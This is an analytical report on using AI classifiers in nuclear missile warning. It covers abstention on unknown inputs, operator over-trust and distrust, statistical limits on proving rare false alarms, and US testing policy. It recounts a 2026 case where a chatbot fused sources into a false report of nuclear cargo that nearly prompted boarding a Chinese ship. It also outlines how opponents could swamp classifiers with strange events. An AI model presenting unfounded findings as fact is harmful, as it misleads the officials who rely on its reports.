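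Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the impossibility results to the area under the ROC curve. Both papers advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere, but they also find that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones, which fits the perfect scores on photographs and noise in the radar test.

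Designers can get around the theorems only by making assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, and in missile warning they can make a good one. A rocket that can carry a warhead to another continent must release a lot of energy and produce a hot plume. A simple threshold detector could therefore refer any bright, climbing object that the classifier did not recognise. The detector would not show whether the rocket was part of an attack, and it would be less reliable for cruise missiles, which fly low and have much fainter exhausts.

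*GEPC* (2026) applies a related idea to radar images, treating empty sea as familiar and anything containing a ship as unfamiliar. A warning system trained only on harmless background would need no examples of attacks, but a research rocket would be as unfamiliar to it as a missile.

### Where the unknown case goes

When a classifier declines to answer, the quickest option is to wait for the next reading. Early in a missile's flight, a few more seconds of data may make an unfamiliar track recognisable. Referring the case to another sensor takes longer, because a radar cannot check a distant launch until the missile rises over the radar's horizon. A person can start examining the raw data at once, but this takes minutes that a leader may need. A two-minute check leaves 23 minutes if the time from detection to decision is 25 minutes, but only one minute if it is three.

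When a classifier declines to answer, there may sometimes be nobody to refer the case to. If the Patriot computer had labelled the British Tornado "unknown" in 2003, the isolated crew operating it might have held fire, but they would have had only a minute and little other information to identify the aircraft.

A machine that retaliates automatically needs a rule for unknown cases. If it treats them as harmless, an attacker can avoid retaliation by using a weapon the machine doesn't recognize, but if it treats them as hostile, the launch of a new type of satellite launcher could start a war.

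Suppose a detector refers half of all new attacks and 5% of harmless events. By Bayes' rule, a referral then has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it raises a one-in-a-million chance of attack to about one in 100,000 and a 1% chance to about 9%. At 9%, launching would be far from justified, but the risk would also be far too high to ignore.

A surge of referrals would be stronger evidence that something unusual was happening, since the usual rate is 11 a day. But a broken sensor or a new satellite could also cause a surge. If the detector referred 90% of tracks from a new viewing angle, roughly as in the radar test, 6,500 such tracks a month would produce about 195 referrals a day. A war could have a similar effect by filling the sensors' view with unfamiliar events when analysts had the least time.

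### Provoking abstentions on purpose

An opponent can make a classifier abstain more easily than make it report a missile, because producing something strange is enough and the opponent doesn't have to imitate a missile. Examples include an odd pattern of fires or flashes, or a laser that dazzles the satellite.

If 100 such events appeared together and each took an analyst two minutes to check, ten analysts would need 20 minutes to clear them. A real launch could wait in the queue for most of the time a leader had to respond. Designers could rank the referrals so that analysts saw bright, climbing objects first, but the opponent could then imitate those features, though this would be harder.

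An opponent could also try to avoid abstention by making a missile fly like a familiar satellite launcher. The classifier would label it confidently, and the missile's flight data would resemble the training data, so neither kind of detector would refer it.

### What abstention buys

Abstention protects best against false alarms from sensor faults and natural events that look nothing like a launch. In 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a false alarm. A classifier that had not been trained on such reflections might have abstained if they looked different enough from a rocket plume. Abstention would have done little about the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which arose in computers downstream of the sensors.

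Abstention protects less well against missed attacks than against false alarms, because detectors are worst at recognizing new things that resemble old ones. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that engineers can evaluate abstention only if their test data include the kind of case on which the program should abstain. For a first nuclear attack, engineers would have to invent those cases.

Abstention is still useful in conventional air defence, because crews meet many unfamiliar objects and engineers can use each referral to improve the classifier. It can also help in nuclear warning while people make the decisions. In automated retaliation, it is a safeguard only when someone is there to take the referral. A system like Perimeter exists for when the leaders are dead or out of reach, so its designers would have to decide in advance what it should do when the classifier answers "unknown".

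## How operators respond to rarer and more confident alarms

An operator's response to a classifier's alarm depends partly on what they have come to expect from earlier alarms. Someone who has seen hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a real one, and someone who has hardly ever seen a false alarm may accept one without checking. Engineers who test a classifier without operators will not see either effect.

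### Too many false alarms

Psychologists call the loss of belief after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured it in an experiment published in 1995. Students worked on another task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which alarms were real, so when a quarter were real they responded to about a quarter.

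Matching is a poor strategy. If students cannot tell which alarms are real and respond to a quarter of them, they ignore three-quarters of the real ones and still spend effort on a quarter of the false ones.

The effect seems weaker when people can check an alarm for themselves. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied nearly 500 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored real ones or reacted to them more slowly. The controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and often acted before the alert sounded.

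The Space Force's filter should therefore do little harm to the operators who sort tracks, and will probably help them somewhat. False tracks will still far outnumber real events, so operators will not get into the habit of believing every track.

### Too few

If alerts later in the warning chain become so accurate that nearly all of them are right, an operator who used to look for missiles among harmless tracks would instead be looking for an occasional mistake among correct alerts. People often miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

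Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2005 that people miss targets more often when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools that the volunteers missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Suppose these figures also held for operators looking for a classifier's mistakes. If 100 of every 1,000 alerts were false, operators would miss 16 of them. If a better classifier cut the false alerts to 10, operators would miss three. A tenfold cut in false alerts would therefore bring only about a fivefold cut in the number that got past the operator.

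Fleck and Mitroff showed in 2007 that part of the effect came from haste. When volunteers could go back and correct their last answer, they missed far fewer rare targets. Wolfe's group later found that corrections helped much less in a harder search that resembled baggage screening. It also found that people who see few targets keep their ability to recognise them but demand stronger evidence before reporting one, which is the same as raising a detector's threshold.

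Mistaken nuclear alerts are far rarer than any event in these experiments. NORAD held only six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983, so most officers who worked there would never have taken part in one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. It can make them act on a false alarm, or fail to act because no alarm sounded.

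Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for automation bias in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

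The researchers also scored each participant's knowledge, experience and familiarity with AI. About 20% of people with the lowest scores changed their answer after the AI's advice, compared with 25% of those with middling scores and 16% of those with the highest. Learning a little about AI seems to make people trust it more, until they know enough to be more careful.

These percentages understate how often people gave way when the advice contradicted them. The advice was right only about half the time, so it would have contradicted about half of the first answers. If nobody changed an answer that the AI agreed with, a rate of 25% means that people gave way in about half of the disagreements. The advice was no better than a coin toss, but participants knew only how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested. When the description claimed extensive testing, the share who changed their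 answer after AI advice rose by 1.7 percentage points. It rose by 3.5 points in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft or allowed less time.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. After adjusting for factors such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

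Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing. The researchers also adjusted for this, though a score from five pictures is a rough measure of skill. Timing may have contributed too, since the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

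The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible when identifying aircraft. But a missile classifier could truthfully be described the same way after tests on thousands of routine launches, and an officer would learn little from that about its accuracy in a first nuclear attack.

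The study also doesn't cover people who fail to act because the machine is silent, since every participant who could revise an answer had received advice.

More accurate machines may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to decline as people gain knowledge and experience of AI, though he thinks AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend mainly on how confident states are that they could still retaliate after a first strike. His survey with Kahn suggests that the decline may not come at once, because people with middle scores for knowledge and experience of AI trusted its advice most. A short course on a new classifier could move a warning centre's staff towards those scores.

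### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore correct information from machines. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The Navy's investigation supports a slightly narrower claim, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

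Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than a person. One embarrassing false alarm could likewise make officers less willing to rely on a classifier that is more accurate than they are.

The cadet study reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, but the numbers do not fit its description of these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The researchers analysed 516 trials by cadets. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them, which gives only about 519 trials with AI advice of any kind. The 516 must therefore include nearly all the trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

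The study counts 229 cases in which cadets rejected correct advice. If their first answers were as accurate as in practice, correct advice would have contradicted them only about 60 times. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet and the AI probably gave the same right answer, so the cadet had no reason to change it. The same counting would make automation bias look rarer than it was. Assuming the same accuracy as in practice, cadets would have switched to the AI's wrong answer in about 10% of the cases where it contradicted their right one, and the public in about 35%.

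### Petrov's reasons for doubt

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported the 1983 satellite alarm as false, distrusted it because it lacked visual confirmation, the satellite system was new, and he thought five missiles were too few to start a nuclear war.

Such doubts can matter a great deal under the launch rule described earlier. In the crisis example, an alarm raised the chance of an attack from 1% to 99%, but only to about 50% if false alarms were 100 times as common. An officer who knows that a system is new has reason to allow for the higher rate. Suppose also that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few missiles as the alarm showed, while nearly every false alarm would show only a handful. The chance would then fall back to 1%, the same as before the alarm. These numbers are invented, but each doubt changes a quantity that the rule uses.

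An officer might have neither doubt if software combined the data from every sensor and showed only a message that an attack was under way, with 98% confidence. The software could have handled routine launches correctly for years, so it would not seem new. Engineers might have retrained it the week before, which can change how it responds to unfamiliar events, but its name and screen would be the same.

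Such a message would not include the number of missiles. The designers could easily add it, but the officer would still have to know whether the software had already taken it into account. If the 98% already reflected the small number of missiles, lowering the figure would count the same evidence twice. If the software had learned to recognise single missiles and ignored how many there were, the officer ought to lower the figure a great deal. Petrov did not face this problem because he knew roughly what his system measured and that judging the size of the attack was up to him.

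His reasoning could also have been wrong. A country might fire a few missiles first to destroy an enemy's command posts or blind its radars, as Russian officers may have feared in 1995. Software that overrode an officer's idea of a normal attack would then be useful. An officer can judge whether he or the software is more likely to be right only if the software shows what its classification is based on.

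### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report produced with AI. CNN described the episode in September, relying on unnamed sources, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The tool was a chatbot, not a warning classifier, and it had no sensor, alarm threshold or measured error rate.

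An analyst in a special operations command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to put the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. One source said the report "almost started a war". According to CNN, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials checked the report more closely and found the mistake.

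The commands involved did not comment, and CNN could not find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Later accounts, such as The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, retell CNN's story without independently confirming it. The claim that the warning almost caused a war is one person's opinion.

If the account is right, officials were misled in large part because the report came in a standard format they were used to trusting, and they could not tell from its appearance that a chatbot had supplied the main finding. A fused verdict on a warning screen could hide a weak source in the same way. The late check worked because somebody went back to the original material, and because intercepting a ship takes long enough that there was still time to do so. A president with a few minutes to respond to a missile warning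 might not have time for such a check.

### Displays and training that might help

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania policy institute, argues that the danger of military AI comes more from how people use and over-rely on it than from the technology itself. This claim is too strong for missile warning, where a classifier's errors can be serious even when people use it carefully. But the risk of over-reliance is a good reason to test displays and training as carefully as the software.

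One option is to show operators each sensor's reading separately and let them draw the conclusion. The closest evidence comes from a simulated air-defence task that Crocoll and Coury reported in 1990. Some participants received information about an aircraft's identity, and others received a recommendation about whether to engage it. Both kinds of aid helped when they were correct, but wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information about identity. But separate readings take longer to interpret, and a tired officer may combine them less accurately than software would.

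Another is to have the software give reasons, as the Pentagon's request for AI alerting tools requires. But Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The methods that worked best made people check the answer for themselves.

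A useful test of any display therefore has to measure both how often operators give up a wrong answer when the AI is right and how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects cyberattacks on drones, measures both by recording operators' decisions before and after they see the AI's advice. A display that only made people trust the software more would improve the first figure and worsen the second.

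Training with known false alarms has the best evidence. In 2007 Wolfe's group interrupted long searches for rare targets with short sessions in which targets were common and volunteers were told immediately whether they were right. The volunteers then kept looking carefully when targets became rare again. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. A warning centre could insert invented alerts, some based on reflections or computer faults, so that officers could practise rejecting confident false alarms.

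*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a related measure for cyber defence, in which the software would regularly send people a sample of cases it could have handled alone and keep a record of everything it hid from them. The researchers have not yet tested the idea. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), who examined Army and Navy air-defence accidents in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also recommend changes to training, design and procedures.

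Training officers with invented alerts is risky in a nuclear warning centre. In November 1979 a simulated attack reached NORAD's live screens and officers took it for a real one. Officers who expected exercises might also mistake a real alarm for an exercise. Training on separate equipment would avoid the first problem, but officers would then know that every alarm there was an exercise, so they would get less practice at doubting a verdict that might be real.

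## How far a rare false alarm rate can be measured

An officer deciding whether to trust an alarm would like to know how often the system has been wrong. Usually the most dangerous errors have never been observed, so the record gives only an upper limit on their rate. That limit depends on how many chances the system has had to make such errors.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of making an error in each trial. The chance that it gets through n unrelated trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. If p were high enough to push this chance below 5%, an error-free record would be surprising, so statisticians rule out such values. The highest rate left is the 95% upper limit, which solves

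(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so with more than about 30 trials the answer is close to

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients cannot rule out a death rate of 3%.

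The rule assumes that the trials resemble the cases people care about and that one trial's result does not depend on another's.

### Missiles that the Space Force's filter might discard

In the Space Force's proof of concept, the false track filter discarded no real events among more than 100,000 tracks. Only the real events count toward its miss rate, however. If there were about 83 of them, as the usual ratio implies, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3 ÷ 83, or 3.6%. At five real events a month, a filter with that miss rate would discard about two a year.

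The true rate may be far lower, and the developers may have tested the filter on more real events than that, perhaps by adding some from older records. If half the tracks had been real, the limit would be 0.006%. To bring the actual limit down to 0.1%, the developers would need 3,000 real missiles, or 50 years' worth at five a month. A war could supply them much sooner, though hundreds of similar missiles fired from one region are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated launches.

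The test measured false alarms much more precisely than missed attacks. With roughly 100,000 false tracks, the statistical margin on the 80% cut is only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Engineers can also express what they already know about the filter as a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this, and warns that cautious 95% limits can lead to bad decisions when people rely on them later. For example, a commander who treated the 3.6% limit as the filter's actual miss rate might switch it off. Operators would then have five times as many false tracks to sort and might overlook a missile.

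With so few missiles, however, the prior largely determines the estimate. Suppose engineers expect the filter to discard one missile in 1,000, and are as sure of this as if they had already seen it handle 1,000 missiles. After 83 missiles without an error, their estimate would be one in 1,083. Someone who started by thinking every miss rate equally likely would estimate one in 85.

### Thirty thousand years without a false launch

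For false launches, each year of operation counts as one trial. Showing by observation alone that an automated system launches by mistake less than once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years of operation without a false launch. The United States has watched for missile attacks for about 65 years without a false launch, which gives an upper limit of 4.6% a year on the chance of one, or once in 22 years. People made the launch decisions in that period, so the record is weak evidence about a machine that launches on its own.

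*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA, describes the same obstacle for software in general. Its examples of life-critical software include aircraft controls and the arming of nuclear warheads. It calls a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. A system that caused one false launch in 10,000 years, or about 88 million hours, would meet that definition.

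Their main example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers who ran one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Extra copies help even less in missile warning, because copies of the same program make the same mistakes when they receive the same satellite data.

Engineers sometimes try to save time with reliability growth models. They repair each fault as it appears, track the failure rate, and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, its engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

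Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from more than a million years to 1.3 years. The exception doesn't help much with missile warning, because real tracks accumulate too slowly. Suppose software considers launching each time it processes one of the 6,500 tracks a month. To stay below one false launch in 10,000 years, it may make at most one mistake in 780 million tracks. By the rule of three, showing this would take 2.3 billion harmless tracks without a mistake. At a tenth of a second each, a hundred computers could process them in about a month. But satellites supply only about 78,000 tracks a year, so recording 2.3 billion real ones would take the same 30,000 years.

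Other specialists largely agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify claiming only relatively modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful. He shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He thinks doing so is worthwhile because engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Quantifying reliability seems possible for sorting routine tracks, since the errors are common enough to count.

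### What simulation and component analysis add

Simulators can generate billions of tracks, but they include only the kinds of event that their programmers thought of. Suppose the programmers leave out a kind of harmless event that accounts for one in 10 million real tracks, and the classifier mistakes half of these events for an attack. The software could pass every simulated test, however many were run, and still launch by mistake about once in 250 years.

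Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. One failure in a simulation gives engineers something definite to investigate.

Component analysis divides a false launch into steps, estimates the chance of each and multiplies the results. It works well for physical faults, because manufacturers can run thousands of chips side by side and count how many fail, but badly for design errors, because every copy has the same ones. Such tests might have predicted the failure rate of the kind of chip that failed at NORAD in 1980, but they would not have revealed that NORAD's messages lacked a check for altered numbers.

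Suppose the satellite classifier raises one false alert a year, and a separate radar classifier wrongly confirms one in 10,000 of them. Multiplying these rates gives one false alert confirmed by both classifiers every 10,000 years. But engineers would need about 30,000 of the satellite's false alerts to show that the radar classifier errs so rarely on them, and collecting that many would take 30,000 years. They could instead test the radar classifier on ordinary false tracks, since 30,000 of those accumulate in less than five months. But ordinary false tracks are mostly easy cases, and whatever caused the satellite classifier's error might also make an alert hard for the radar classifier.

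Butler and Finelli give an example of the error that multiplying failure rates can cause. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed the programs failed independently would estimate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Multiplying upper limits can also give a combined limit that is too high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule of three's pessimism compounds when probabilities are combined. If two components have each completed 1,000 trials without an error, each has an upper limit of 0.3%, and the product of the limits is nine in a million. If their errors are unrelated, and every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the true product is higher is less than 1%, compared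 with the 5% that the rule of three allows for each component.

Engineers can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proof needs no test events, but the specification may be wrong. A proof would not have prevented the Soviet alarm of 1983 if the software did what its designers intended when sunlight reached the detectors.

### What engineers know about each kind of system

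| | Threshold-era systems | Learned classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary clutter | NORAD counted conferences, under definitions that changed | Engineers can count mistakes on labelled tracks before anyone uses the classifier |
| Rare causes | Engineers could work out some from the rule, but found the serious ones after an alarm | Engineers can test only the events they have recorded or thought to simulate |
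| Repair after a false alarm | Engineers change the part at fault | Engineers add examples and retrain, which can change other scores |
| Evidence that survives the repair | Most of it, if the other parts stay the same | Little, until engineers repeat the tests |

A classifier's developers can measure its errors on archived tracks that they kept out of its training. Ten years of tracks at the Space Force's rate would total 780,000. If the classifier raised a false alarm for one track in 10,000, it would raise about 78 on the archive, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. With more data, the developers could estimate the rate separately for each satellite, season and region. They could test a threshold detector on the same archive if the archive included readings below the threshold.

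The readable rules of older systems helped engineers fix the causes of false alarms more than anticipate them. Soviet engineers, for example, seem to have dealt with sunlight reflections only after the alarm of 1983. Once engineers had found the cause of an alarm, they could usually remove it without disturbing the rest of the system, though they still didn't know how many other causes remained.

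### Evidence lost in retraining

When engineers retrain a classifier, its error-free record applies only to the old version. If they retrain every month, no version gets more than a month of live use. By the rule of three, a month with no false alerts is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about three a month.

Engineers can recover part of the evidence by running the new version on archived tracks, which may take only hours. They can also examine every track on which the new and old versions disagree. These checks cover only the events in the archive, and two versions with the same test results may behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

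Repeated testing on the same examples can also make a classifier look better than it is. A classifier that misses 3.6% of missiles has about a 5% chance of detecting all 83 missiles in a test. If engineers test 20 such classifiers, the chance that at least one gets a perfect result is 64%. If they keep that one, it will still miss 3.6% of missiles, like the others.

Strictly speaking, any repair to ordinary software also starts a new record, but the programmer can read exactly what has changed, whereas retraining usually changes most of a network's weights. According to Sodders, the Space Force planned to add its filter without disrupting the existing processing software. The older software's record would still apply to that software, but not to the combined system, because the filter could discard a missile the older software had detected.

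### Military testing policy in 2026

The main American rules for testing learned classifiers in military use are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual covers missile defence and concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. It requires testers and programme managers to do several things that bear on rare errors:

- They must keep an independent test set from the developers. It must have no examples in common with the training data and must include out-of-distribution inputs.
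- They must document where the data came from and what the model's limitations are.
- They must plan how to test retrained versions and keep track of changes to the model and data.
- They must detect changes in incoming data and support ways to return to an earlier version if problems appear.
- They must include simulation in their plans for testing "infrequent and dangerous conditions".

The secret test set addresses the problem of choosing among many versions, as long as testers add new examples. The manual also notes that training on the same data several times can produce different models. But it allows the independent test set to contain synthetic data, and it sets no general maximum error rate. Each programme defines its own targets, and testers must quantify risks only "where possible". A programme could follow these rules without showing that a catastrophic error would happen at most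 once in 10,000 years.

The manual does not apply to generative AI, such as the chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship, or to programs that learn by trial and error. It took effect about a year after the Space Force published its filter's results, so it can't have applied to that test.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers non-binding guidance. The office responsible for it says on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that the methods are still emerging and that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry is from April 2026, lists no newer policy on testing AI, but it also omits the 2024 manual, so it may be incomplete.

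A separate policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a classifier that only informs officers may fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending that summer. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

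The Pentagon is also trying to approve technology faster. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* (2026) describes a September 2026 instruction that connects operational evaluations to the automated systems that deliver new software. This could help with retraining if each new version had to pass the full set of tests before release.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026), a Pentagon memorandum on anti-drone systems requires the armed services to reuse one another's test results and bars them from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This approach could cause problems if the Pentagon extended it to missile warning. For a learned classifier, a new region or a new round of training could be such a change, even if the equipment looked the same.

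DIU requires companies offering missile-warning software to document how their training and test data were generated. The government could use this documentation to check whether a simulator had produced most of the attacks in the data, or whether test examples had also appeared in training. DIU prefers, but does not require, automated retraining and validation against representative operational tests. It expects companies to demonstrate their products in an unclassified environment, where real warning data would probably not be available. A good demonstration would therefore be weak evidence of performance on those data.

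### Fail-safe reviews

An article in War on the Rocks suggests applying the principles of civil nuclear safety to AI in nuclear command and control. Under performance-based regulation, a regulator sets the level of safety and lets operators choose how to reach it. American regulators aim for less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of running a reactor. People can compare estimates with experience because the world's reactors have together run for about 20,000 years, and five commercial reactors have had major meltdowns. A regulator could set the same target for nuclear warning systems but could not check it this way, because there are only a few of them and together they add a few years of experience each year.

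The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposes a broader examination called a fail-safe review, which is a periodic, independent study of how a state's nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Congress required one in 2022, and NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress. Its examples of fail-safe measures are coded locks on weapons, safety switches and the rule that no single person can launch. These measures guard mainly against accidents and rogue operators and would do little against a false warning that everyone in the chain believed.

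In Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), published on 17 September, Isabelle Williams calls for reviews that take AI into account. She argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold:

- Systems behave largely as their designers intended.
- Human judgement remains central to decisions.
- Engineers can adequately test and validate the technology.

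Butler and Finelli's work shows that the last assumption was already doubtful for extremely rare failures before learned classifiers came into use. Reviewers can still learn a lot without measuring the rate of false launches. They could ask how many real missiles a filter's test contained, which unusual events the engineers tried, when they last retrained the classifier and which tests they repeated. Williams also wants reviewers to look beyond command and control, because AI in intelligence analysis and cyber operations can influence how leaders interpret a warning.

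A state can review its own systems without negotiating with anyone. NTI and its partners have held workshops on such reviews with experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Russia, which runs one of the two largest warning networks, is not among them.
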